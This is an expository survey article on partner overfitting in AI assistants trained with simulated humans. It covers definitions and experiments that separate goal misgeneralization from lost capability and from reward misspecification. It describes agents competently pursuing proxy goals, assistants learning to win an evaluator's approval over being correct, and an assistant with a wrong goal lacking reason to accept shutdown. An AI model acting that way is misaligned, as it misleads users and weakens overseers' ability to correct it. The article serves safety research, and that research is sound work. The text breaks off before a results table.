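# Partner overfitting: telling a wrong goal from lost ability in assistants trained with simulated humans

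## Simulated humans in training and the possible explanations of failure with real people

An AI assistant is a program that works with a person towards the person's goal, such as drafting a letter over several messages, changing a flight booking, or building a house in a computer game. Developers often train assistants by reinforcement learning, in which the program tries out behaviour over many episodes and shifts towards whatever earns more reward. In training, another program usually plays the human's part. This program is called the *human model* (also the simulated human or, for chat assistants, the user simulator). An assistant trained this way can do well with its training partners but badly with new ones, including real people, a problem called *partner overfitting*.

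### Why developers use a stand-in

Reinforcement learning requires thousands of interactions, which are hard to get from people. Phan, Huynh and colleagues point out in *MIMESIS* (2026), a paper on building simulated users, that human conversations are costly to collect and difficult to reproduce. Simulation is also safer because no real user has to deal with an undertrained model, an advantage that Suh, Raj and colleagues note in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026). *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) describes the intended sequence, in which the assistant improves offline against the simulator before it interacts with real users.

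Developers can instead train assistants on recordings of real conversations, an option Suh and colleagues also describe, but a recording cannot react. If the assistant asks a question that nobody asked in the recording, no answer exists, so training provides no evidence about whether asking was a good idea.

### The assistance game

Researchers usually model this situation as an *assistance game*, in which a human and an assistant share the same reward, which depends on a goal only the human knows. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) introduced it as cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, in a paper titled *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Fern and colleagues had studied a similar model in 2014 that treated the human as part of the environment rather than as a player.

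Take a person who is building a house out of blocks and has a plan for it. The assistant can place and break blocks too. It sees the site and everything the person does, but it cannot see the plan. The example follows a game set in Minecraft, a block-building computer game, that Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, built for training assistants. Their formal definition has these parts:

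- The state s: the blocks now standing and the positions of the two players.
- The human's action h and the assistant's action a: moving, placing a block, breaking a block, or doing nothing.
- The goal θ (theta): here, the plan of the house. Chance draws θ and the first state from a distribution p(s₁, θ), and only the human sees θ.
- The shared reward R(s, h, a; θ): in the building game, +1 for each block correctly placed or broken and −1 for each mistake, whoever made it.
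- A rule that gives the probability of the next state from the current state and both actions.
- A discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which makes later reward count for less.

A policy is a rule for choosing actions. The human's policy π_H chooses on the basis of the state and θ. The assistant's policy π_A has only the history to go on, that is, all the states and actions so far. Put the two together and they have a joint expected return:

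J(π_H, π_A) = E[ R(s₁, h₁, a₁; θ) + γ R(s₂, h₂, a₂; θ) + γ² R(s₃, h₃, a₃; θ) + … ]

J(π_H, π_A) is the expected discounted reward that the pair collects in an episode, averaged over all the plans the human might have. A *best response* to a fixed human policy π_H is any assistant policy π_A that maximizes J(π_H, π_A).

The framework is attractive because the shared reward gives the human a reason to teach and the assistant a reason to learn, even though the goal does not mention teaching or learning. But it does not give them a shared way to communicate. The optimal pair of policies in the 2016 paper is the best the two could do if they coordinated perfectly before the human learns θ, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues leave the problem of how to achieve that coordination to later work. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026)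 focuses on this problem. The human and assistant have to learn to communicate by watching each other act, and the same actions also have to get the work done.

### What the training rewards

A developer cannot arrange for the assistant and its future users to agree on conventions beforehand, so the developer fixes the human half of the pair. Write π_M for the policy of the human model. Once π_M is fixed, the game collapses into a problem with a single agent. Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, describe the move plainly: they embed the human model in the environment and treat its choices as part of how the world works. Ordinary reinforcement learning can take over from there. What it looks for is

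π_T = the policy π_A that maximises J(π_M, π_A)

which is a best response to the human model. (In practice training gets only near the maximum.) Chat assistants are no different. The objective that Phan and colleagues write down averages the task reward over conversations with one frozen simulator, and only the assistant's parameters change.

That expression does not include π_P, the policy of a real person. Suppose a kind of history that a real person may produce in the first minute comes up in a fraction ε of training episodes. What the assistant does after such a history can change J by at most ε times the difference between the best and worst possible returns. Two assistants that differ only in what they do after such a history therefore earn the same training score if ε is zero, and almost the same score if ε is one in ten thousand, even if their behavior is completely different from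 that point on.

An assistant trained with a simulated human won't necessarily fail with real people. Neural networks often behave sensibly in new situations, and a person who acts like the simulated human will get the same help. But nothing in training rewards success with people who act differently, so any good behaviour with them is a by-product.

*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) observes that if we could accurately predict what people will do, coordinating with them would only require learning a best response to that prediction. The difficulty is that π_M differs from π_P, partly because people act differently when an assistant is present. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that people generally do not do best by acting as if the assistant were absent, and they tell designers to expect users to teach deliberately. For example, a person might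 lay three blocks slowly to show the assistant something, which a model of solitary builders would never do.

### Partner overfitting and cross-play

Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) noticed in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* that agents that learn together can overfit to one another's policies. They measured the effect by pairing agents from separate training runs, which is now called *cross-play*.

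A small game from Hu and colleagues shows how badly agents trained together can do with new partners. Two players each pick one of ten levers, and they earn 1 point if they pick the same one. Agents that train together settle on an arbitrary lever and score 1 every time, but if one of them is paired with an agent from another training run, the expected score is 0.1. In a second version, one lever is worth only 0.9 points. Two strangers who think it through should both pick that lever because it is the only one that stands out, but agents that maximise their score with their own training partner will never choose it.

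Programs for chess and Go mostly don't suffer in the same way, even though many of them train entirely against copies of themselves. Carroll and colleagues use two small game trees to explain that an unexpected move by an opponent helps the agent, while one by a partner hurts it. In the competitive game, the agent expects 3 points but gets 7 because the human makes a mistake. In the cooperative game, the agent expects 8 points, but the human does something it didn't expect and both get 1.

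A drop in score with real people is still not proof of partner overfitting, because some people are simply slower builders than the model. Let J(π_P, best) stand for what a person would achieve with the best response to that very person. The drop then splits into two parts:

J(π_M, π_T) − J(π_P, π_T) = [J(π_M, π_T) − J(π_P, best)] + [J(π_P, best) − J(π_P, π_T)]

The first bracket is the difference between the two partners under ideal help, and only the second depends on the assistant. Carroll and colleagues estimate J(π_P, best) by training an extra agent directly with the test partner. This works when the test partner is a program but is rarely practical with a real person.

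### Kinds of human model

How far π_M lies from π_P depends on how the developer builds the model, and there are roughly four ways.

The oldest approach assumes that people pursue their goal well. A *reward-maximising* model takes θ and acts to earn as much reward as it can, often with some noise. In the common version, Boltzmann rationality, the probability of a whole course of action is proportional to exp(β × its return), so a large β gives a near-perfect human and β = 0 gives a random one. Laidlaw and Dragan (2022), in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, say that such models need little human data and carry over well to new environments, but that people's errors are not random noise. Someone who has taken the longer route to work four days running will probably take it on the fifth, but the Boltzmann model still gives the shorter one a higher probability.

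An *imitation-learned* model is trained on recorded human behaviour. In the simplest form, behaviour cloning, the developer records people doing the task and trains a network to predict their next action from the current situation. The network picks up habits that no theory of rational action would predict. However, this method needs recordings of the specific task, and the cloned humans have oddities that the people they copy do not. For example, Carroll and colleagues had to make their cloned humans take a random action whenever they got stuck. An assistant that trains with such a partner also adapts to these oddities.

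Cloned players also tend to be weaker than the people they copy, at least where the task takes planning. *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (Jacob, Wu and colleagues, 2021) therefore proposes a *mixed* model called piKL. It searches for actions that earn reward, but with a penalty for straying from the cloned policy. The penalty is λ times the KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. The model ranges from a nearly pure imitator when λ is large to a nearly pure reward maximiser when λ is small.

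For chat assistants, the human model is a language model that plays a user. The easiest way to make one is to give an existing assistant model a task description and tell it to act as the customer. Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flipping the Dialogue* that developers have trained these models to be thorough and well organised, while real users put in little effort and reveal what they want gradually. They instead train a model on the human side of recorded conversations and steer it with a short statement of what the user wants. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) lists further habits of simulated customers, such as giving all their details at the start and changing course without complaint when the agent makes a mistake, where a person would push back. In the set-up of Suh and colleagues, the user's intent plays the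 role of θ. The simulator and the language models that award the reward are given this intent, but the assistant is not.

### Three explanations of one failure

In the house-building example, suppose the simulated person used in training plans all openings in advance. It leaves a gap wherever a window will go, and breaks one of its own blocks only when it has built a row too many. The assistant learns to help this partner well. Then a real person builds the front wall solid, four rows high, and knocks one block out of the top row to make a window. The assistant's help goes wrong, and the question is why.

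The assistant may be stuck because its training almost never included a finished wall with a single hole in it. It fills the hole, opens it and fills it again, or stands in a corner. No plan for any house would explain these actions. This is *capability misgeneralization*, where the agent no longer acts competently in the new setting.

Or it misreads the person. A best response to the human model has to treat each human action as evidence about θ, and it weighs that evidence by how the model would have acted:

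P(θ | history) ∝ p(s₁, θ) × π_M(h₁ | s₁, θ) × π_M(h₂ | s₂, θ) × …

Suppose, using invented numbers, that two plans are equally likely before the block breaks. One has three rows, and the other has four rows with a window at the top. The simulated person would break that block with probability 0.30 under the three-row plan and 0.01 under the window plan. The assistant should then be 97 percent sure of three rows, and it pulls down the top row all round the house. But the real person cuts windows afterwards, so both probabilities are 0.30 and the broken block is no evidence for either plan. This is a *goal-inference error*, because the assistant would build the right house if it could see the plan. The training need not have gone wrong, since a perfect best response to the human model would make the same mistake.

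The remaining possibility is that the assistant never had the plan as its goal. Whenever the simulated person broke a block, cutting the walls down to that height brought the house closer to the plan and earned reward. Training could therefore have produced an assistant whose goal is to keep the walls no higher than the last break, which matched the plan only because of the simulated person's habits. This assistant would also pull down the top row quickly and without a wasted move. If the person rebuilt the row and cut the window again, the assistant would pull the row down again, and showing it the plan would not change its behavior. This failure is called *goal misgeneralization*, in which an agent competently pursues a goal other than the intended one although its training reward was correct.

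On the building site, the second and third cases can look identical in every block. Zhou and colleagues warn that an unfaithful simulator may push agents in a "wrong" direction, away from what users need, which would fit any of the three explanations. More than one explanation can also apply at once, for instance when a misreading leads the assistant into a part of the site where it gets stuck.

The right repair depends on which explanation is correct. An assistant that gets stuck needs practice in more kinds of situation, which a wider range of training partners may well provide. One that misreads people needs a human model closer to real people, or enough doubt to ask before acting. Neither remedy corrects a wrong goal unless some training partner's behavior makes that goal and the plan call for different actions, and added skill only helps the assistant pursue the wrong goal faster. The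 distinction matters even more for safety. A stuck assistant is useless, but people can usually see that. A person can correct an assistant that misreads them, provided it does not also misread their protest, because the protest is evidence about θ, the goal it is trying to serve. The argument that assistance games make AI safe, including the claim that such an assistant would let a person switch it off, depends on this link between protest and goal. An assistant that pursues something else lacks this reason to give way.

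## Definitions of a wrong goal and of lost ability

An investigator needs a definition that can be applied to an actual record of behaviour to tell a stuck assistant from one with the wrong goal. Later work builds mostly on two papers. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, ask whether the pursuit of some goal explains the behaviour better than an aimless rule does. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, add that the model must have been able to achieve the intended goal. Both papers deal with changes of setting in general, such as a coin in a new place, and a change of partner is a harder case.

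### Agents and devices

An agent that fails because it has the wrong goal still does something well, and Langosco and colleagues turn this into a comparison. Take the record of an episode, meaning the situations the agent met and the actions it took, and call it τ (tau). Perhaps an agent that seeks some reward R produced τ. Or perhaps a *device* produced it, which is a fixed rule d that reacts to what it meets without aiming at anything. Nobody knows the right R or d beforehand, so each explanation averages over many candidates, with a prior weight η (eta) on each:

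p_agt(τ) = Σ_R p_agt(τ | R) × η_agt(R)

p_dev(τ) = Σ_d p_dev(τ | d) × η_dev(d)

For a device, p_dev(τ | d) is the probability that rule d leads to τ. For an agent, the investigator has to assume something about how well the agent seeks reward. A common choice is to make p_agt(τ | R) proportional to exp(R(τ)), as in the Boltzmann model of a human.

Goal misgeneralization then means that the agent earns little reward in the new setting and that p_agt(τ) > p_dev(τ) on average. If the agent earns little reward but the device explanation fits better, it has lost its ability. We can also use these quantities to infer which goal the behaviour fits best, because the probability of R given τ is proportional to p_agt(τ | R) × η_agt(R).

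The device explanation doesn't always win, even though a long enough rule can reproduce any behaviour, because its weight is spread over an enormous number of rules. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), who devised the test in *Agents and Devices*, count about 10¹⁴ rules for a system that sees only the square in front of it and remembers only its last move. A goal such as "reach the blue balloon" predicts every step of a long walk at once, whereas a rule needs an entry for each situation. In their examples, a system that ran in circles and one that turned whenever it faced a wall both came out as devices. A system can pursue a goal clumsily and still come out as an agent, as did one that took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away.

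The thermostat is hard to classify because the rule "heat when it is too cold" and the goal "keep the room near this temperature" are about equally short, so its classification depends on the prior weights. Orseau and colleagues accept this and call the resulting probability subjective.

### The check on a grid

Langosco and colleagues tested the formulas on a 20-by-20 grid. The candidate goals were all the squares the agent could reach, plus "wherever the goal is in this episode". A device's only input was whether the next square was empty, a wall, the start or the goal. The researchers scripted four kinds of behaviour and computed how well each explanation fitted, with lower numbers meaning a better fit.

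| Scripted behaviour | −log p_agt | −log p_dev | Probability of being an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest path to the goal in its training position | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Wrong goal: shortest path to the old position after the goal has moved | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Lost ability: random moves from an unfamiliar start | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| Shortest path to the goal wherever it is | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

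The formulas classified both failures correctly, but this was an easy version of the problem. The researchers used scripts instead of trained networks. The wrong-goal script walked straight to a square on the list of candidate goals. The lost-ability script moved at random for 50 steps unless it crossed its memorised route. Neither explanation fits a random walk well, and the device explanation fits better by only 3 units out of about 70.

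Real assistants that have lost their ability may instead loop, like the one in the house example that repeatedly fills and reopens a hole. The test should handle this, since a very short rule can describe a loop. A half-competent assistant would be a much harder case, and the grid check did not include one.

### CoinRun

The best-known experiment of that period used CoinRun, a video game in which the player starts on the left and dodges enemies and obstacles. The only reward is 10 points for reaching a coin. During training the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall, and the agent learned to get there reliably. Langosco and colleagues then put the coin in random places. The agent generally ignored it and continued to the end of the level, still coping with the obstacles. It had kept its ability, and the reward had been correct throughout. In their conference slides, Langosco and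 colleagues compared this with a capability failure in the same game, in which a change of contrast corrupts the image the agent receives.

They also tried placing the coin randomly in some training levels. Doing so in just 2 percent of levels made agents far more likely to go for the coin, and more such levels helped further. The researchers counted deaths and getting stuck separately from reaching the end without the coin, so that they would not mistake an agent that lacked ability for one with a wrong goal. Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment and found that scattering the training coins over the last fifth of the level was enough for their agent to find coins anywhere.

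Two percent is not a general threshold, though. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) trained agents in three kinds of small maze and varied the share of levels in which the proxy goal and the intended goal require different behaviour. In two of the mazes, ordinary training produced the wrong goal until that share reached about 10 percent. In the third, 1 percent was enough to prevent it. They also proved that an agent that fully pursues the proxy goal can count as good enough if the share is no larger than the shortfall that training tolerates. Including a few unusual users in a pool of simulated ones may therefore not prevent an assistant from learning the wrong goal.

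Langosco and colleagues also examined the network, which has two outputs. The *actor* picks the next action, and the *critic* estimates how much reward is still to come. Training uses the critic's estimate to improve the actor. On 950 images from different stages of the game, the critic's estimate was much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and a visible coin made no discernible difference to it.

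The critic had also learned a proxy, but its estimates fitted "be at the wall", while the agent's actions fitted "go right". When the researchers made the end wall permeable, the critic's estimate peaked just in front of the wall, where the coin used to be. An actor following that estimate would have stayed there or come back, but the agent ran through the wall all 114 times it got that far.

This means that an assistant's value estimates are an unreliable guide to its goal. They could be highest when the house is finished, as they should be, while its actions serve a different goal. One network can contain signs of several goals, so "the agent's goal" is shorthand for the goal that its actions fit.

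### Capable, and consistent with another goal

Shah and colleagues wanted a definition that works for any learning system, including ones trained without reinforcement learning. It rests on two terms.

A model is *capable* of a task in a setting if tuning it to do the task well there is quick compared with training a model from scratch. Tuning can mean rewriting the prompt or training on a small amount of extra data. The untuned model's behaviour is *consistent with a goal* in a setting if an observer can view it as doing the corresponding task well.

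Goal misgeneralization occurs when a model in a new setting is capable of the intended goal, but its behaviour is inconsistent with that goal and consistent with some other one. The definition does not require the model to represent a goal internally or to want anything. Shah and colleagues call their account of capability provisional and do not specify how fast "quickly" is.

One of their examples involves a model that acts much like an assistant. They gave Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, ten sample dialogues in which a computer asks the user for two unknown values and then evaluates an expression such as j + o − 6. Gopher then handled expressions with one or three unknowns correctly. But when given 6 + 2, which has no unknowns, it asked "What's 6?" before answering. It could do the arithmetic, and its behaviour fitted the goal of asking the user at least one question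 first.

In the house example, suppose the assistant would learn to leave the top row alone after 50 episodes with people who cut windows late, whereas training from scratch takes 100,000 episodes (both numbers are invented). The assistant was then already capable of helping these people. If its behaviour before those 50 episodes also fits the goal "keep the walls no higher than the last break", it meets the definition of a wrong goal.

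The assistant that keeps filling and reopening a hole might also recover after only 50 episodes of tuning. It would then meet the capability condition but still not count as having a wrong goal, because filling and reopening a hole accomplishes no real task. Shah and colleagues rule out such cases by requiring a non-trivial task on which the model scores close to the maximum. Quick recovery after tuning therefore does not prove that an assistant has a wrong goal, and an investigator also has to identify the goal the assistant is pursuing instead.

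### Where the definitions disagree

An assistant trained with a simulated partner who only ever wanted flat roofs might efficiently build a flat roof for a real person who wants a pitched one. It gets little reward but is clearly pursuing a goal, so Langosco and colleagues' definition classes this as a wrong goal. Shah and colleagues' definition does so only if a little tuning would get the assistant to build pitched roofs. If it would have to learn to build them from scratch, this is a capability failure. Shah and colleagues' definition suits a developer better because it separates an assistant that needs redirecting from one that needs teaching.

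Even CoinRun is not a fully clear case of a wrong goal rather than lost ability. In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) trained a second program to decide when a CoinRun agent should hand over to an expert. A version given the screen image handed over 11.4 percent of the time when the coin was present and never when it was absent. A version given only the agent's internal representation handed over 6.1 percent of the time with the coin and 13.4 percent without it, mostly near ledges. Trinh and colleagues take this as a sign that the agent does not represent the coin. If so, the agent can already run, jump and dodge, which is most of what collecting a coin requires, but it would have to learn to detect the coin. Whether that counts as quick tuning depends on how much retraining one allows.

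The definitions can also disagree about simple proxies. As with the thermostat, the same behavior can be described as a goal, "keep the walls no higher than the last break", or as a rule of about the same length, "if a block stands above the last break, remove it". Shah and colleagues' definition requires only that the behavior fit a goal, so it classifies this case as a wrong goal. The agent-and-device test could favor either description.

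Another test, suggested by *Discovering Agents*, is whether the system would adapt if its actions had different effects. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe would not grow if the pipe were wider. An experimenter could swap the assistant's controls for placing and breaking blocks, and give it time to learn of the swap. If it changes controls to keep the walls low, that goal describes its behavior better than lost ability does.

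*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) replaces the yes-or-no verdict with a score. A policy's score is the highest goal-directedness that any utility function in a chosen class yields. The result still depends on the observer, because someone has to choose the class.

The newest formal definition, in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026), is stricter about competence. It requires the agent to be optimal for the training reward during training. In the new settings, the agent must be optimal for some other reward and very poor on the original one. Read literally, this excludes a CoinRun agent that occasionally runs into a monster. The definition suits proofs, but the 2022 versions are more useful for diagnosing an imperfect assistant.

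The definitions all count a goal-inference error as a wrong goal, which is unhelpful. An assistant that misreads a person and competently builds the wrong house meets every one of them. Shah and colleagues include a toy example in which an assistant concludes from Alice's past bookings that she likes expensive night flights.

### When the change is a new partner

Langosco and colleagues admit that multi-agent systems do not fit naturally into a division between agents and devices. They do not elaborate, but the building game illustrates the problem.

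Two players build the house, but Orseau and colleagues assume a clearly identified system that receives inputs and returns outputs. An investigator can meet this assumption by treating the person's moves as part of what the assistant observes and computing the probability of the assistant's moves alone. "Low reward" must again mean low compared with the best possible help for that same person.

The list of candidate goals must also include "the plan of whoever is present", just as the grid check included the goal that moved. A good assistant builds a different house for every person, so without this addition, a perfect helper seems to pursue a new fixed house in every episode. People also change their plans halfway. Orseau and colleagues scored a walk that headed for one balloon and then turned to another. When their model allowed a change of goal, the agent explanation scored 30.3 and the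 device explanation 64.5 (lower is better). When it did not, the agent explanation scored 92.1, worse than the device explanation. Langosco and colleagues did not allow for such changes in their grid check.

The hardest problem is that the best action depends on what the partner will do next. Suppose the assistant can move in four directions and carries blocks to where it expects the person to build. The simulated human always started with the north wall, but the real person starts with the south wall. The assistant takes ten steps, mostly north. Each of the ten would be the best step towards finishing the house if the partner were the simulated human, but only two are the best with the real person.

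Orseau and colleagues' formula for an agent that makes mistakes at an unknown rate gives, for k best moves out of T with one best move out of four each time,

p = 1 / [ (T + 1) × C(T, k) × 3^(T − k) ]

where C(T, k) is the number of ways to choose k moves out of T. For ten best moves out of ten, p is 1/11. For two out of ten, it is about 1 in 3.2 million. Choosing directions at random would produce the same ten steps with a probability of about 1 in 1.05 million. If the only candidates are this one goal and the random mover, with equal weight, the probability that the assistant is an agent pursuing the plan is above 0.9999 with the simulated human in the calculation and 0.24 with the real person. The ten steps are the same in both.

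Both calculations are worth doing because they answer different questions. Using the simulated human in the formula shows what goal the assistant seems to pursue, given the partner it learned to expect. Using the real person shows whether the assistant pursues that goal competently with that person. An assistant that passes the first calculation but fails the second has kept the goal and lost the ability to pursue it with this partner. Anyone who runs only the second calculation could easily mistake the assistant for a device with no goal.

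Shah and colleagues' definition does not need the formula, since the new partner is the new setting. The investigator tunes the assistant briefly with that partner and checks what goal its behaviour served before the tuning. This is easy when the partner is a program, but even 50 episodes are a lot to ask of a real person.

### A wrong goal or a wrong reward

Everything so far assumes that training rewarded the right behaviour. If it rewarded the wrong behaviour, the failure is *reward misspecification*. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) illustrates the difference with two experiments. In one, human feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing the evaluators but no better at being correct, so the feedback was rewarding the wrong thing. The other is the coin experiment, in which training rewarded the right thing.

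Langosco and colleagues suggest scoring bad behaviour with the training reward to tell a misspecified reward from a misgeneralized goal. The behaviour scores high if the reward was misspecified and low if the agent's goal misgeneralized.

When an assistant is trained with simulated humans, whether its bad behavior with real people counts as wrong generalization depends on where the reward comes from. In the building game, the reward compares blocks with the actual plan, so an assistant that flattens a real person's walls would lose points under its own training reward. Suppose instead that a chat assistant's reward is the simulated user's rating at the end of the conversation, and that the simulator gives top ratings to long answers full of headings, which real users find tiresome. This assistant learned what training rewarded, so it hasn't generalized wrongly. More varied conversations with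 the same simulator would only reinforce the habit. The developer has to change the reward, for example by having a separate judge check the answer against what the simulated user was supposed to want.

The developer can find out which case applies by scoring the failed conversation the same way as in training. If the simulator gives it a high score, the reward may be at fault.

Friedl and colleagues prove two related results about systems that answer questions and earn reward when an evaluator believes the answer. If the evaluator makes mistakes in training that follow a learnable pattern, every fully capable system ends up giving the answers the evaluator would believe, even where the system's own best guess differs. If the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, this outcome is possible but not certain, provided that training does not favor some equally capable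 systems over others. A capable enough assistant is therefore certain to fail in this way if its simulator approves of the wrong things in training, and may fail if the simulator is right throughout training but would be wrong about unfamiliar users.

That last case shows a gap in the scoring test. An assistant that has learned to win approval would also get high marks from the mistaken simulator in the new setting, which looks like misspecification even though training never rewarded anything wrong. Shah and colleagues base their criterion on the feedback the system actually received. If that feedback was correct but fitted several goals, they call the failure goal misgeneralization. Their criterion is more practical because a developer can check the rewards given in training but not all those that might have been given.

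Sometimes the records do not show whether the reward was faulty or the model learned the wrong goal from a sound reward. InstructGPT, an early chat model from OpenAI, gave detailed advice on stealing from a grocery store. Shah and colleagues suspected a misgeneralized goal of being informative, but the people who rated its answers in training had been told to put helpfulness first and may have preferred such advice. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out that the two faults can also occur together. A simulator with odd tastes can distort the reward while the assistant learns a proxy goal from the simulator's predictable habits.

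### Hadshar's objection

Hadshar (2023), in *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI via Misaligned Power-Seeking*, doubts that anyone can apply the distinction reliably. Researchers see only what a system does, so they cannot know which goal it has learned, if any. And outside toy settings, a wrong goal often comes with a loss of ability. Hadshar's example is a program for classifying skin lesions that was more likely to call a lesion malignant if the photograph contained a ruler. Shah and colleagues list it as goal misgeneralization, with "detect rulers" as the goal. But the program also fails to recognise malignant tumours in more varied photographs, which looks like a lack of ability. In an interview that Hadshar cites, Victoria Krakovna, one of Shah's co-authors, conceded that the two can be hard to distinguish.

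Later work gives the objection some support. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) studies agents that propose their own targets and then estimate whether they can reach them. Judging a target takes ability, so an agent that misjudges what it can reach will also pursue bad targets. An assistant that overestimates its skill with roofs might start on a roof that the person never wanted, and the labels "wrong goal" and "lost ability" would both fit.

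The complaint about hidden goals is easier to answer. Both 2022 definitions concern behaviour, and a developer who knows that an assistant reliably acts as if it wanted low walls can predict the damage without knowing how it works inside. Studies of the CoinRun critic and of the missing coin also provide evidence from inside the network. They found two proxies in one network and no trace of the coin, which complicates the account of a wrong goal.

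The overlap also doesn't prevent us from telling the two apart, as long as someone can name the proxy goal. Abdel Sadek and colleagues scored their agents on both the proxy and the intended goal. The misgeneralizing agents did well on ordinary levels, and they still collected plenty of proxy reward on levels that separated the goals. An agent that had lost its ability would have scored badly on both goals there. The skin program allows a similar check. Researchers could measure how well it detects rulers, then retrain it briefly on photographs without them. If it soon recognises tumours, it already had most of the ability, but if it needs as much training as a new program, Hadshar's reading is better.

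The rest of the objection is serious for assistants. The researchers who moved the coin knew which proxy to look for, because they had built the test levels to separate the coin from the end of the level. A developer whose assistant fails with real people starts with only disappointing conversations and no candidate goal, and could invent a goal to fit almost any of them. A proposed goal is credible only if it also predicts what the assistant will do with a new partner.

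## Testing whether the assistant has kept its abilities

A developer can check an assistant's competence before proposing any goal for it, by putting it in the situations that new partners create and seeing whether it still acts sensibly. Most of the evidence comes from the cooking game Overcooked. In its original form, both players know that the goal is to serve soup, so an agent that does badly may be clumsy or may expect the wrong moves from its partner, but it can't have misjudged what the partner wants made.

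### Cooking with a cloned human

In Carroll and colleagues' version, two cooks share a small kitchen. They put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps, put the soup in a dish and serve it for 20 points. Teamwork is hard for a different reason in each of the five kitchens. Cooks in Cramped Room easily collide, while in Forced Coordination neither can serve a soup alone. Coordination Ring and Counter Circuit are loops, so the cooks may get in each other's way if they walk in opposite directions.

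The researchers recorded about 16 games between pairs of people in each kitchen and divided them into two sets. They cloned a human model for training from one set and a *proxy human*, used only as a test partner, from the other. Some agents trained with the human model, others with copies of themselves (*self-play*), and others in a population of agents that learned together.

The self-play and population agents did very well when paired with agents like themselves. With the proxy human, they struggled to match the score a plain clone got in their place, while agents that had trained with the human model did much better. Sixty real people then each played all five kitchens with one type of agent. The advantage of training with the human model was smaller with real people, but the overall difference was statistically significant. Agents trained this way did better than the alternatives in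 three kitchens and about as well as the better alternative in the other two.

Many of the failures looked like lost ability. In one kitchen with two pots, the self-play agents used only the top one. If the person was filling the bottom pot, the agent stood waiting for soup that nobody was making. In Coordination Ring, the self-play agents expected traffic to move in one direction and kept bumping into people until the person gave way.

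Carroll and colleagues raised the possibility that their human model helped only because it was more erratic than a self-play partner, and so led the agent into a wider range of states. If so, it would hardly matter whether the model resembled people. They thought this unlikely for two reasons. Population training should also add variety, but it didn't help. Their planner also lost much of its score with the proxy human, even though it worked out a near-optimal plan afresh at every step, so no state was unfamiliar to it. Its plans seemed to depend on the partner moving without delay, and people play much more slowly.

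The planner shows that an agent can be competent in every state and still fail because it predicts its partner badly, but it doesn't show that the learned agents failed for the same reason. Carroll and colleagues accepted that practice in enough states might recover most of the lost performance, and they suggested training one agent on arbitrary kitchens to test this.

### More varied partners

In *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* (2021), Strouse, McKee and colleagues trained an agent without a human model, using a method they called Fictitious Co-Play. They first trained 32 self-play agents that differed only in their random starting weights, and kept three versions of each: untrained, half-trained and fully trained. They then froze all 96 and trained a new agent to work with any of them.

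The Fictitious Co-Play agent made 10.6 deliveries per episode with a proxy human. A version whose training left out the untrained and half-trained partners made only 4.7. With a partner that had learned nothing, the two agents made 8.6 and 1.0 deliveries respectively. In a study with 114 people, Fictitious Co-Play scored higher than self-play, population training and training with a model that imitates humans, and people preferred it to all three.

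This is good evidence for the variety explanation, since these partners resembled humans only in that some of them were bad at the game. People stand still for most of an episode. A self-play agent rarely practises with a partner who does that, but an agent trained with beginners often does. Participants also noticed that some agents walked around them while others got stuck until the participant moved. However, a clumsy partner both leads the agent into new states and behaves differently in them, so the experiment can't separate the effect of practice in unfamiliar states from that of practice with unfamiliar partners.

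In *Evaluating the Robustness of Collaborative Agents*, Knott, Carroll and colleagues (2021) wrote tests that check different abilities separately. They borrowed from unit tests in software engineering, where a programmer writes down an unusual input and the correct output. In a *state* test, the right action is the same whoever the partner is, such as picking up a dish that somebody has left on a counter. In an *agent* test, the right action depends on the partner. For example, if the partner insists on delivering the soup it is holding, the agent should get out of the way. Some agent tests also require memory, such as noticing that the partner has stopped playing and taking over its tasks.

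None of the agents trained with reinforcement learning scored above 65 percent. The tests were reasonable, because a hand-written planning agent at its most capable settings passed 86 percent of the state tests and 95 percent of the agent tests that needed no memory.

Knott and colleagues also tried starting training episodes in situations taken from recorded games between two people. This raised the pass rate in almost every category, but the average reward with a set of held-out partner models stayed the same or fell. A developer who looked only at the average reward would have concluded that the change was useless or harmful. In early trials with real people, the participants varied so much that the researchers could learn little without a huge sample.

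### Adding states without adding partners

The most direct test of the variety explanation comes from Gessler, Dizdarevic and colleagues (2025), in *OvercookedV2*. They wanted agents to practise in the states that strangers create without ever practising with strangers. The method works in rounds:

1. Take ten agents with different random seeds, pair them with one another and let them play.
2. Save every tenth state from these games in a buffer.
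3. Train each agent with copies of itself as usual, but start every episode in a state drawn at random from the buffer.
4. Empty the buffer and repeat with the improved agents, for ten rounds in all.

The total amount of training is the same as in ordinary self-play, but an agent can start an episode in a kitchen where a stranger has left plates on the far counter. It then plays with a copy of itself, so it can learn to cook from there without learning which way the stranger tends to walk around the kitchen. If it later does better with strangers, the likely reason is that it practiced from those starting states.

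The results below are average scores. The gap is the difference between self-play and cross-play, calculated before rounding.

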